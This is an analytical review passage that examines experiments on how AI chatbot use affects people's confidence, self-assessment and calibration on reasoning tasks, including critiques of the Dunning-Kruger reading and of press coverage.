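The exclusions are more troubling. Each group began with 250 people, so Fernandes and colleagues dropped five from the ChatGPT group and 43 from the unaided group, nearly all for finishing too quickly. Having to send ChatGPT a message for every question slows people down, so someone in a hurry would have been dropped only from the unaided group. People who rush through alone probably score badly, and low scorers tend to overestimate their performance most. Leaving them out may have made the unaided group look better at judging its own performance than it should. If they knew they were guessing, though, leaving them out could have had the opposite effect. Fernandes and colleagues also don't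 state that they split the sample at random.

The preprint also has some inconsistencies. It gives the unaided group's average score as 9.71, but reports averages of 9.50 for the 25 members who had taken the LSAT before and 9.52 for the 182 who hadn't, which imply an overall average of about 9.52. If the average was 9.52, the unaided group overestimated by 4.1 questions, and the interval above would move down by about 0.2. However, the reported test of the difference in scores fits 9.71 better. A figure caption also describes the bias as larger with AI, although the model's estimates for that study show a smaller bias with AI. None of these problems would make the result evidence that AI causes overestimation.

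The hard-easy effect is another reason for caution, because the test was much easier with ChatGPT. A rough calculation from the reported standard deviations suggests that self-estimates in the unaided group were only about 0.3 of a question higher for each additional right answer. On that pattern, someone who scored 13.3 without AI would guess about 14.6, which is 1.3 too many. The ChatGPT users scored 13.3 on average and guessed 17.1.

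This comparison exaggerates the effect of ChatGPT, because a score of 13.3 is well above average for people working alone but typical for people using ChatGPT. Luck also affects any 20-question score, which makes self-estimates look less responsive to scores than they are. Still, a gap of 2.5 questions is large, and it suggests that people gave themselves nearly full credit for the questions ChatGPT helped them get right, whereas unaided people who do better than their peers give themselves much less credit.

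AI did not detectably change how far off a typical user's self-estimate was, but people may have been less sceptical of the chatbot's answers than of their own.

People using ChatGPT also seemed less sceptical when rating individual answers. They were more confident in both their right and wrong answers, by eight or nine points on the slider. Their average confidence in wrong answers was 82.6, higher than the unaided group's average for right answers. But the two groups were about equally bad at telling right answers from wrong ones, with AUCs of 0.62 and 0.61.

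### Two opposite accounts of the same result

The paper's title, *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (*Computers in Human Behavior*, volume 175, 2026), fairly describes the table above. Aalto University's press release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, is harder to defend. In it, the university reports that half of the participants worked without AI, but not that this half overestimated their performance just as much. It also reports that all ChatGPT users overestimated their performance, although Fernandes and colleagues note that some were very accurate.

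The headline is true in the sense that people with ChatGPT gave higher self-estimates, but their scores were also higher by the same amount. The press office is only partly to blame. Fernandes and colleagues list the finding that AI "leads to overestimation of performance" among their contributions, even though they report in the results of Study 2 that overestimation was slightly larger without AI.

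Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey mostly about whether language models can monitor themselves, cite the same work for nearly the opposite conclusion. They write that AI tools "can help mitigate systematic overconfidence in humans" but sometimes make self-assessment less precise. The preprint's data don't support the first claim. Average overestimation was 0.09 of a question lower with ChatGPT, a difference indistinguishable from zero. They may have meant the weaker Dunning-Kruger pattern among ChatGPT users, but that pattern concerns which people overestimate, and it can change while average overestimation stays the same.

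These two descriptions are of the same experiment, so the difference between them doesn't mean that the literature is divided. The experiment shows that people overestimate their work while using AI, but not that AI causes them to overestimate it.

### Evidence from other tasks

*Designing Against Deskilling* also had a group without AI. On the six-question final test, this group underestimated its scores by 0.93 questions on average, and the group with an ordinary AI assistant underestimated its scores by 0.53. The hard-easy effect, in which people tend to underestimate their scores on easy tests and overestimate them on hard ones, may explain this. The test was probably easy, since nearly half of the unaided group got everything right or (presumably less often) everything wrong. The average AUC was 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with it.

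Neither measure differed significantly across the experiment's five groups, three of which had received feedback or rewards meant to keep them thinking for themselves. If only the unaided group and the ordinary AI group were compared, the 0.4-question difference in self-estimates would just pass the usual threshold for significance. But five groups make ten pairs, so one borderline result isn't surprising. If the difference is real, AI made people slightly more confident relative to their scores, which in this case made their self-estimates more accurate.

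Results are similar for open-ended work. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, had people plan events and gave some of them AI advice. The advice improved the plans, which covered 55.5% of the points in a complete plan, compared with 43.5% without it. People who felt more confident before they started wrote more complete plans, and the advice didn't detectably change that relationship.

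Colombatto and colleagues go too far in concluding that their participants were well calibrated with or without AI, because the most confident people could write the best plans even if everyone were overconfident. And confidence after finishing, which is closer to what a self-estimate measures, was not significantly related to how complete the plans were.

Only one of these experiments found that people clearly judged themselves best without AI. In *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration*, Cheatle and Banks (2026) had people make diagnostic decisions and varied how much of the remembering and how much of the judging they could hand over to AI. Confidence matched accuracy most closely among people who worked without AI. People who handed over only the judging became overconfident, while those who handed over both became underconfident.

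More help did not produce more overconfidence, as it should have if AI simply inflated confidence. Accuracy may have risen faster than confidence. In an invented example, a woman working alone gets 60% of cases right and feels 62% sure. With help on the judging, she gets 65% right and feels 75% sure, so she is overconfident. With help on everything, she gets 90% right and feels 80% sure, so she is underconfident even though her confidence has risen. Alternatively, people who had handed over nearly all of the work may have lost confidence because they felt they no longer understood the case. Separate figures for accuracy and confidence would distinguish the two explanations, which a single calibration score can't do.

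The result deserves less weight than Study 2 of Fernandes and colleagues because it comes from a five-page conference paper, a format that researchers often use for early findings. But it does show that where AI seems to harm calibration, it can make people either overconfident or underconfident, depending on which part of the work they hand over.

Any adviser, not just AI, may also affect people's self-knowledge. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, showed 295 people 80 faces, half photographs of real people and half computer-generated, and asked which were real. Every face came with a prediction, which was labelled as coming from humans for some participants and from AI for others. The researchers had made up all the predictions so that exactly half were right in each group.

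Labeling the guidance "human" or "AI" made little difference. Accuracy was 67% with the "human" label and 66% with the "AI" label. Meta-d′, which measures how much information people's confidence gives about their accuracy, was 0.09 with the "human" label (95% interval 0.04 to 0.18) and 0.13 with the "AI" label (0.03 to 0.18), and the intervals overlap almost completely.

Both values are also very low. The participants' d′, which measures how well they told the faces apart, was about 0.9, so their confidence ratings contained only about a tenth of the evidence in their answers. Pearson and colleagues conclude that people in both groups could reflect on their judgements effectively, which seems too favourable. Participants were somewhat selective in using the guidance, though, following it for about 30 of the 40 faces where it was right and 17 of the 40 where it was wrong.

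This experiment can't show whether guidance made people worse judges of themselves. Pearson and colleagues took their unaided baseline from an earlier study and used only its accuracy, which was 67%. Participants also didn't talk to a real AI system, whose fluent explanations might affect confidence more than a label does. The experiment does suggest that merely believing advice comes from AI has little effect on how well people know when they are right.

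### What changes with stronger models

GPT-4o got 68% of the law-school questions right, and much stronger models are now available. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) repeated the task with newer models. They gave 559 people ten LSAT-style questions, again with a chat window beside each question and at least one required message. One group saw only GPT-5's answers, and another saw its answers and a summary of its reasoning. A third group used gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model that anyone can download, and saw its full step-by-step reasoning before its answer.

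All three groups overestimated their scores. The table puts them beside the earlier groups, as shares of the questions on each test.

| Group | Actually right | Believed right | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (Study 2) | 49% | 68% | 20 points |
| GPT-4o (Study 1) | 65% | 83% | 18 points |
| GPT-4o (Study 2) | 67% | 86% | 19 points |
| GPT-5, answer only | 62% | 79% | 17 points |
| GPT-5, summary of reasoning | 61% | 81% | 20 points |
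| gpt-oss-20b, full reasoning | 55% | 79% | 24 points |

Average AUCs in the three new groups were between 0.56 and 0.59, so people using newer models still had trouble telling which of their answers were wrong.

But the experiment doesn't show what happens when AI is nearly always right, because the researchers deliberately chose questions on which the two models performed equally well, and each model got five of the ten right. GPT-5 was therefore less reliable in this experiment than GPT-4o had been two years earlier. The experiment also had no group without AI, so, like Study 1, it can't show whether AI caused the overestimation.

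Self-estimates can change very little when performance changes. People who saw gpt-oss-20b's full reasoning got seven percentage points fewer questions right than people who saw only GPT-5's answers, but believed they had done equally well. The full reasoning may have misled them, or the different model may have been responsible, and the study's design can't separate the two. In all five groups with AI, people believed they had got between 79% and 86% of the questions right.

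If that belief stayed the same while AI improved, overestimation would turn into underestimation. Someone who accepted every answer from a chatbot that was right 95% of the time would get 19 of 20 questions right. If she still guessed 17.1, like the ChatGPT users in Study 2, she would underestimate her score by almost two questions without having become more modest or better at judging her work.

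People's estimates of their own scores will probably rise as models improve. Estimates rose by about as much as scores did when people had GPT-4o instead of no help, and participants in Study 1 thought that ChatGPT alone would get 17.7 questions right. Users who hear that newer models rarely fail on such questions may guess that they got 19 or 20 right. Those guesses would be about right on average, but users would again not have judged their own work.

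An estimate that is too low can also do harm, because people who doubt good answers may replace them with worse ones. This may already be happening, as people using GPT-4o scored slightly lower in both studies than the model did alone. In *Explaining Too Much?*, where the models got only half of the questions right, people in all three groups did better than the models, by between 0.5 and 1.2 questions out of ten. Part of that improvement comes from the selection of questions that the models got wrong, some of which people may find easy. Even so, a better AI leaves people with fewer errors to correct and more right answers that they could change to wrong ones.

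Accurate self-estimates also become less useful as AI improves. Knowing that a chatbot is right 98% of the time does not help people find the 2% of answers that are wrong. That requires metacognitive sensitivity, which was poor in all the law-school experiments and is harder to measure with stronger models. If people accepted all of that chatbot's answers on a 20-question test, about two thirds of them would make no mistakes, so a researcher could not calculate an AUC for them. She would need about 250 questions to see five mistakes from each person.

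She could use harder questions instead, and people at work are likely to give better models harder jobs too. If the AI is right only 65% of the time on a job, people who believe 85% of the work is right are as far off as they were with GPT-4o. But most unaided people may only be able to guess at questions too hard for a current model, and the hard-easy effect would then bias the comparison in AI's favour.

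## Does AI break the link between skill and confidence?

There is little sign that AI breaks the link between skill and confidence. In the second study by Fernandes and colleagues, people's scores correlated weakly with their self-estimates whether they used ChatGPT (0.34) or worked alone (0.25), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Yet Fernandes and colleagues also report that the Dunning-Kruger pattern, in which low scorers overestimate themselves most, "ceased to exist" among ChatGPT users. That would mean the link between skill and confidence was mostly intact, because the pattern disappears when self-estimates rise in step with scores. If everyone guessed 16 out of 20 whatever they scored, there would be no link, but the pattern would be very strong, because someone who scored 8 would guess eight points too high and someone who scored 16 would be exactly right.

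### The dispute over the Dunning-Kruger pattern

Researchers usually show the pattern by sorting people into quarters by score and plotting each quarter's average score beside its average self-estimate. Kruger and Dunning explained the large gap in the bottom quarter by arguing that people who lack a skill also lack the means to notice their mistakes. But the same plot can appear when low scorers are no worse than others at judging their own performance.

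Suppose 1,000 people are equally good at a test and would each average 10 out of 20 over many attempts. They all slightly overestimate their ability and guess 12. On one attempt, some score 7 and others score 13 by chance. Those who scored 7 overestimated by five points, and those who scored 13 underestimated by one, although everyone had the same skill and made the same guess. This is an example of regression to the mean. A very low score is usually partly due to bad luck, which doesn't affect the self-estimate.

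Measuring skill more accurately removes the effect of luck, but less skilled people may still overestimate themselves more. People with only a vague idea of how they did will guess close to a flattering default, such as 12. That guess is far too high for someone who deserves a 7 and about right for someone who deserves a 12.

McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, tried to separate these explanations. They gave 151 students and graduates 48 visual puzzles to measure skill, then 90 more on which people rated their confidence and afterwards estimated their total score. Because skill and overestimation were measured on different puzzles, luck on one set couldn't create a link between the two. Less skilled people still tended to overestimate their scores more, with a correlation of −0.43 between skill and overestimation.

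Less skilled people were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, as the double burden predicts. But their M-ratio, which adjusts for how well someone does the task, was no lower, and they were less confident than skilled people. McIntosh and colleagues then estimated how much of unskilled people's greater overestimation came from their scores and how much from their metacognition. Nearly all of it came from their lower scores. Differences in metacognition had a weak effect in the other direction, or none.

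Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, looked for two patterns that regression to the mean and self-flattery shouldn't produce. If less able people have less insight, their self-assessments should be more scattered, and the line relating self-assessment to ability should bend. The researchers detected neither pattern among 929 people who rated their own intelligence and took a reasoning test. *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (2023) attributes the even scatter to the study's recoding of people's answers, so the scatter result is weaker evidence than it looks.

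The best evidence for a real effect comes from Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*. They repeated two of Kruger and Dunning's experiments with 3,515 people on grammar and 3,543 on logic. (The logic group is the unaided sample that Fernandes and colleagues borrowed for their first study.)

Their model describes a person who starts with a belief about her ability and revises it according to how many questions she thinks she got right. She is wrong about whether an answer was right with probability ε. At 0 she always knows, and at 0.5 she might as well toss a coin. When ε is high, she learns little from taking the test and stays close to her starting belief, so low scorers overestimate even if everyone has the same ε. To represent the double burden, Jansen and colleagues let ε fall as scores rise:

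$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_0 - \alpha \times \text{share of questions right}$$

In the best-fitting version for the logic test, ε fell from 0.5 for someone with nothing right to 0.35 for someone with a perfect score. On both tests, there was strong statistical evidence that letting ε vary with score fitted better than using one ε for everyone. However, it reduced the squared error in predicting people's self-estimates by only 1.6% on logic and 1.0% on grammar. Plots by quarter couldn't have shown this difference, because the two versions differ mainly among the very highest and lowest scorers.

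McIntosh and Jansen disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both found that low scorers are worse at telling which of their answers are right. They differ over whether this adds to overestimation, but even Jansen's results imply that most of the usual pattern would appear without it. The debate continues, and University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head* describes a newer study in *Psychological Review* that also attributes the pattern to flawed statistics.

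### A model with bias and noise

Fernandes and colleagues knew that plots by quarter can mislead, so they based their claim on a statistical model. It gives each person a skill level, θ, which determines the share of questions she is likely to get right:

$$\text{expected score} = \Phi(\theta)$$

The function Φ turns a position on the bell curve into the share of the curve below it. A θ of 0 means 50% right, and a θ of 1 means 84%. The person's self-estimate depends on the same skill, with two changes:

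$$\text{expected self-estimate} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta + b}{\sigma}\right)$$

A positive bias, b, raises everyone's self-estimate. When σ is 1, self-estimates differ as much as people's skills do. A σ above 1 pulls self-estimates towards 50%, so they differ less. With no bias and a σ of 2, someone who gets 84% right would expect 69%, and someone who gets 16% right would expect 31%. Fernandes and colleagues call σ "metacognitive noise", but it doesn't make anyone's guess more random. They count the Dunning-Kruger effect as present only if b is above 0 and σ is above 1.

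Take two people: Cara, whose θ is −0.5, and Dan, whose θ is 1. Cara gets 31% of the questions right. With the values for people without AI in Study 1, her self-estimate is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-0.5+0.23}{1.78}\right)=\Phi(-0.15)\approx 44\%$$

which is 13 points too high. The table gives the same calculation for Dan and for the other groups.

| | b | σ | Cara's error | Dan's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
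| Study 1, without AI | 0.23 | 1.78 | +13 points | −9 points |
| Study 1, with ChatGPT | 0.45 | 1.01 | +17 points | +8 points |
| Study 2, without AI | 0.75 | 1.53 | +26 points | +3 points |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT | 0.63 | 1.13 | +24 points | +8 points |

In Study 1, people without AI show the classic pattern, in which Cara overestimates and Dan underestimates. With ChatGPT, both overestimate. σ is almost exactly 1, but Cara's error is still twice Dan's because Dan is near the top of the scale and has less room to overestimate. Fernandes and colleagues write that the effect ceased to exist, meaning that they could not distinguish σ from 1, but low scorers still overestimated more than high scorers.

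Cara's θ describes how well she does under the conditions of the test. In the ChatGPT rows, she gets 31% right even with the chatbot, so she is probably a much weaker or more careless participant than the Cara who works alone. The table compares people with equal scores and doesn't show what would happen to one person who started using AI.

### Did the pattern disappear?

Study 2 supports the claim less strongly than Study 1. With ChatGPT, the estimate of σ was 1.13 (95% interval 0.93 to 1.36). Under the model, there was about a 90% chance that σ was above 1, so the effect may well have been present but too weak to detect. Without AI, the estimate was 1.53 (95% interval 1.18 to 1.96). AI probably lowered σ, but the two intervals overlap.

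The ordinary comparison by quarters shows the pattern in every group. Among ChatGPT users in Study 1, the lowest quarter scored 10.8 on average and guessed 15.3, overestimating by about 4.5 questions, while the highest quarter scored 16 and guessed 17.7, overestimating by 1.7. In Study 2, the gap between the lowest and highest quarters was 0.73 standard deviations with ChatGPT and 1.42 without it. By this measure, AI roughly halved the gap but did not eliminate it.

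Part of that reduction comes from ChatGPT making people's scores much more alike. When the best and worst scorers are closer together, the difference in their overestimation will usually be smaller too, even if people judge themselves just as before. In Study 2, the standard deviation was 2.4 questions with ChatGPT and 3.6 without it. In Study 1, 136 of the 246 participants scored 14, 15 or 16, and nobody scored higher. So many people tied that the four "quarters" contained 110, 59, 55 and 22 people. Study 1 also had nobody quite as good as Dan, who would average nearly 17.

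One way to allow for this is to ask how much overestimation falls with each additional right answer. A rough calculation from the correlations and standard deviations in Study 2 gives these figures:

| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of self-estimate with score | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Rise in self-estimate per extra right answer | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Fall in overestimation per extra right answer | 0.56 | 0.71 |

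By this measure, the pattern was about a fifth weaker with ChatGPT. The difference of 0.15 has a margin of error of about 0.22, so the true difference could be zero.

This calculation may understate what AI did. When people's skills are more alike, luck accounts for more of the differences in their scores, and regression to the mean creates more of a false pattern. The model tries to correct for this by treating skill as separate from the score. But it gives everyone in a group the same b and σ, so it assumes that equally skilled people are equally optimistic. If one of them guesses 12 and another guesses 20, the model has to attribute the difference to skill or chance. People surely do differ in optimism, and this could distort σ in either group.

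AI may have weakened the Dunning-Kruger pattern, but the size of the change is uncertain. The correlations don't suggest that AI weakened the link between scores and self-estimates. In Study 1 the correlation was 0.32 with ChatGPT, close to the 0.34 in Study 2, and its difference from the 0.25 without AI could easily be due to chance. Making scores more alike would normally lower the correlation, so it is less likely that these figures hide a large weakening of the link. Even a correlation of 0.34 is low, since it means scores account for only about 12% of the variation in people's self-estimates.

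These experiments also can't test whether the better reasoners among the ChatGPT users were more confident, because none of those users took the test alone. The correlation shows only whether people who did well with the chatbot thought they had done well. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, which is that AI may have made participants about equally skilled and equally unaware of how they did, without removing the cause of the Dunning-Kruger effect.

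### Does knowing about AI make people overconfident?

Fernandes and colleagues also asked ChatGPT users to rate their own knowledge of AI on a 31-item questionnaire. People who rated themselves higher on the technical understanding part overestimated their task scores slightly more. The correlation was 0.21 in Study 1 and 0.20 in Study 2.

A correlation of 0.2 means that self-rated technical understanding accounts for about 4% of the differences in overestimation. A participant whose self-rating was one standard deviation above average would overestimate by roughly 0.7 or 0.8 questions more than an average participant. The other two parts of the questionnaire, on judging AI critically and using it in practice, had weaker correlations with overestimation, between 0.05 and 0.14.

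People who claimed more technical knowledge of AI guessed that they had scored higher, but their ratings had almost no relationship with their actual performance (−0.06 and −0.04). One explanation is that knowing how AI works makes people trust it too much. Another is that some people rate themselves highly on everything, including their knowledge of AI and their performance on a logic test. Fernandes and colleagues could have checked this by giving the same questionnaire to the group without AI, but they didn't. If people with high self-ratings in that group overestimated their scores just as much, knowledge of AI would explain little of the overestimation.

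People who said they understood AI were slightly more overconfident and no better at the logic test. Aalto University quotes one of the researchers, Robin Welsch, as saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", and calls the result a reversal of the Dunning-Kruger effect. But the data don't show that literacy causes overconfidence. Nor do they show a reversal, which would require high scorers on the test to overestimate most.

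### Koch's decoupling proposal

In March 2026 Koch proposed a broader account of what AI does to self-knowledge, called "AI-mediated metacognitive decoupling". The Dunning-Kruger effect concerns two things, how competent people are and how competent they think they are. Koch argues that with AI researchers need to track four: the output that people produce, their understanding of it, their calibration, and their assessment of their own ability. Decoupling occurs when

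- output improves much more than understanding,
- self-assessment rises about as much as output, and
- calibration gets worse or fails to improve.

Someone who can't program might use a chatbot to build a working website, learn almost nothing about code, and conclude that she is a fairly good programmer. Koch expects experts, and people who get outside feedback or stop to reflect, to be less affected because they have other evidence about their ability.

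Study 2 fits the second condition well, since ChatGPT raised self-estimates about as much as scores. But this means people overestimated their joint work with ChatGPT about as much as their work alone. Self-knowledge gets worse only if people take the joint score as a measure of their own ability. Participants in Study 1 don't seem to have done this, at least not fully, because they thought they would have got about five fewer questions right without ChatGPT. Nobody measured understanding, so the first condition is untested there. The third condition is easy to meet, since both worse and unchanged calibration satisfy it.

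Koch also draws self-assessment with AI as high and flattened across skill levels, and cites the weaker Dunning-Kruger pattern as support. If skill means the score with AI, a flat line would make the pattern stronger, as in the example where everyone guesses 16. The drawing makes more sense if skill means what people can do alone. A chatbot could bring weak reasoners' work close to the level of strong reasoners', and both might then feel equally confident. This is plausible, but the ChatGPT experiments did not measure how unaided skill relates to confidence with AI.

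One of Koch's three predictions is that AI will often improve output more than calibration, especially when work is easy to judge on its surface but the reasoning behind it is hard to inspect. On average, scores rose in Study 2 but calibration didn't, which agrees with the main part of the prediction. But Koch based the proposal partly on that study, so it isn't an independent test. It also used only one kind of task, so it can't show whether the effect depends on how easily people can inspect the reasoning.

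Koch also predicts that fluent explanations will raise people's confidence more than they improve calibration, while explanations that show people where their reasoning differs from the AI's will improve calibration and help them decide what to delegate. Koch cites a separate study for each half of this prediction. A proper test would compare both kinds of explanation in one experiment, using the same AI and questions.

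Koch's last prediction is that AI designed only to get a task done will produce larger gains at first and weaker performance once people lose access to it. The main evidence, a school experiment by Bastani and colleagues, supports only the second half. Students who had used an ordinary chatbot did worse than the control group when they lost it, and a version designed to protect learning largely avoided the harm. But contrary to Koch's prediction, the protective version also produced the larger gain while students were using it, 127% compared with 48%.

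None of this tests the whole proposal. Testing it would take a randomised experiment in which everyone also takes a second test without AI. If AI users overestimated their unaided scores more than the control group did, and the difference was largest among those whose work the AI had improved most, Koch's account would have much better support.

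## What happens to confidence when the AI is wrong?

People seem about as confident after wrong AI advice as after right advice. Hints of this appeared in the law-school experiments, but ChatGPT tended to fail on particular questions there, so nobody could separate the effect of bad advice from that of a hard question. In 2026, two research teams controlled the AI's accuracy.

### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

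Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5, which is easy to check by adding the prices.

Some participants worked alone, and others could ask GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random for each person. It gave the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short, confident explanation. Across the three experiments, 1,372 participants gave 9,593 answers.

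In Study 1, people who worked alone got 46% of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71% right when its answer was correct and 32% when its answer was wrong, although they consulted it on only about half of the puzzles. When they did consult it, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about it. They counted a surrender whenever someone consulted the chatbot, got a wrong answer and gave that answer. This happened in 73% of the cases where someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong.

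That count probably overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. In Study 1, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14 points, and people asked for advice on 53% of the puzzles. If wrong advice affected only the people who asked for it, it turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 27% of the cases where they asked. But they followed it in 80% of those cases, so about two thirds of the time they followed it, they would probably have been wrong on their own. Someone who thought hard and reached the same wrong answer would also count as having surrendered.

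Participants in Study 1 rated their overall confidence once, at the end. The average was 65 out of 100 without the chatbot and 77 with it, a rise of 12 points. Accuracy rose by only about 5 points, because the harm from wrong advice mostly offset the benefit of right advice.

Confidence also hardly depended on how often the chatbot had been wrong. Each additional wrong answer lowered a person's confidence by about 1 point (95% interval from a fall of 2.9 to a rise of 0.6). Based on the averages above, each wrong answer should have lowered their score by almost 6 points.

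Study 3 asked for confidence after every puzzle, which allows a closer look. Each person also did one puzzle without the chatbot.

| | Right answers | Confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 53% | 77.5 | 25 points |
| Chatbot was right | 74% | about 82 | 8 points |
| Chatbot was wrong | 38% | about 82 | 44 points |

Shaw and Nave report a single average confidence of 82.2 for all puzzles with the chatbot, and found no significant difference in confidence between puzzles where its advice was right and those where it was wrong (p = 0.68). Converting their estimate back into slider points suggests a difference of less than one point, with a margin of error of about two. The estimate includes puzzles on which people never opened the chat, so the difference may be somewhat larger where they did.

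People's confidence still gave some indication of whether their answers were right. An answer given with 10 points more confidence had 22% higher odds of being right, which would raise a 50% chance to about 55%. This can happen even if people are equally confident after right and wrong advice. For example, people who solved a puzzle themselves may have been more confident in their answer whatever the chatbot told them.

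Averaged over right and wrong advice, people in Study 3 were about 26 points overconfident with the chatbot and 25 without it. In Study 1 the figures were about 26 and 19. So even a chatbot that was wrong half the time added between 1 and 6 points to average overconfidence. These figures assume participants used the slider to report a probability, which they may not have done. The chatbot had a much larger effect on which answers people were overconfident about.

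### Incentives, feedback and time pressure

About half of the participants in Study 3 earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group. They solved 63% of the puzzles with the chatbot correctly, compared with 50% in the other group, but were no more confident and perhaps slightly less. They were much less overconfident, mostly because they got more puzzles right. Everyone who got the money also got the feedback, so the experiment can't show which helped.

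Incentives and feedback also raised people's accuracy on the puzzle they did alone, from 42% to 64%. Compared with working alone, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 19 percentage points with incentives and feedback and 12 without, although the difference between these drops could easily be chance. People may therefore have rejected more bad advice mainly because they had become better at solving the puzzles.

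In Study 2, half the participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy without AI from 47% to 33%. People who used the chatbot at least twice also did worse, scoring 71% instead of 80% after right advice and 12% instead of 20% after wrong advice. But people followed wrong answers about as often with the timer (72%) as without it (75%). Participants also rated their overall confidence, but Shaw and Nave don't report how time pressure affected it.

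### Declining to answer

Letting people decline to answer shows whether they act on their uncertainty, which a confidence rating can't show. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, who could always decline to answer.

The six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text and used a weaker language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which nearly always answered incorrectly. In Study 1a, where participants could question the model live, their rate of "I don't know" and similar responses fell from 36% without AI to 6% with it. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Study 1b used stored answers. In that study, the rate fell from 44% to 3%.

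In Studies 2 to 4, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
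| Study 3, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Only Study 2 measured confidence. Without stakes, people working alone had an average confidence of 29.6 out of 100, which was about 2 points too high. People with AI averaged 75.9, which was 66 points too high. The researchers randomly assigned people to the groups and gave them the same questions, so AI caused overconfidence here, unlike in the law-school experiments.

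The 46-point rise may slightly overstate how much more confident people were in their answers, because it includes ratings they gave after declining to answer. If everyone who declined had rated their confidence at zero, the average for real answers would have been about 36 without AI and 77 with it, which is still a rise of 41 points. Asking about confidence may also have encouraged guessing, since far fewer people without AI declined in Study 2 than in the other experiments.

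Under the payment rule, people should answer only if they think they are more likely to be right than wrong. If p is the chance of being right, the expected gain in cents is

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$$

which is positive only when p is above 50%. On the averages in Study 2, people with AI would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions, and people without it about 7 cents.

With money at stake, people with AI asked for its advice less often in Studies 2 and 3 and got more answers right in all three studies. In Studies 3 and 4, stakes didn't improve accuracy for people without AI, which suggests that people with AI had knowledge they weren't using until mistakes cost them money.

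But even with stakes, people said "I don't know" far less often than usual. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that stakes would make people decline more often, and that AI would weaken this effect. The second prediction failed in all three studies, because stakes raised the rate by a similar number of percentage points with and without AI. In Studies 3 and 4, the relative increase was much larger with AI, but the rate started near zero.

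Without stakes, participants with AI did about as well as if they had copied its answers. One of the 18 stored answers, that the turtle is green, is acceptable under the researchers' answer key. Another described a football team's white shirts with dark blue trim, and "white" was an acceptable answer. Copying would therefore get 6% of the answers right, or 11% if the football answer counts, and participants got between 7% and 11% right.

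### What changes when the AI is usually right

Both teams' designs isolate any effect of AI mistakes on people's confidence, but they can't show how well calibrated people are in ordinary use, where most of the AI's advice is right.

The overall effect on calibration depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose the chatbot in Study 3 of Shaw and Nave had been right 95% of the time, and people had otherwise behaved the same. They would have got about 73% of the puzzles right and been about 10 points overconfident, compared with 25 points without AI. By the same calculation, any chatbot right more than about 54% of the time would have reduced average overconfidence, even though people were just as confident when it was wrong.

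Marcoccia and colleagues also tried their film questions on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They report that all three missed the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives, but were often right on the others. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave acceptable answers to five of the six questions, according to the researchers' answer key. Someone who copied either model's answers would get 83% right, so confidence of 76 would be slightly too low.

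A fall in "I don't know" responses would also be good news if the model were usually right, because people who have just received a right answer have little reason to decline to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether people stop declining to the same extent with such a model.

### Is trusting the AI a sensible policy?

Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time and its mistakes look exactly like its right answers. A user who is 90% confident in everything it tells her is perfectly calibrated, but a researcher who showed her only the mistakes would find her 90 points overconfident. High confidence in an AI's rare errors may therefore result from a good policy for how much to trust it.

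What she should believe about a particular answer depends on her general trust and on any clues she notices:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{r}{1-r}\times L$$

Here p is the chance that this answer is right, r is how often she believes the chatbot is right, and L is the probability of seeing these clues if the answer is right divided by the probability of seeing them if it is wrong. If r is 90% and she notices nothing that points either way, L is 1 and p stays at 90%. If she notices an odd step in the reasoning that is three times as common in wrong answers as in right ones, L is 1/3 and p falls to 75%.

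She can therefore be too confident because her r is too high, which is a mistake about the chatbot, or because she misses clues she could have noticed, which is a failure to monitor.

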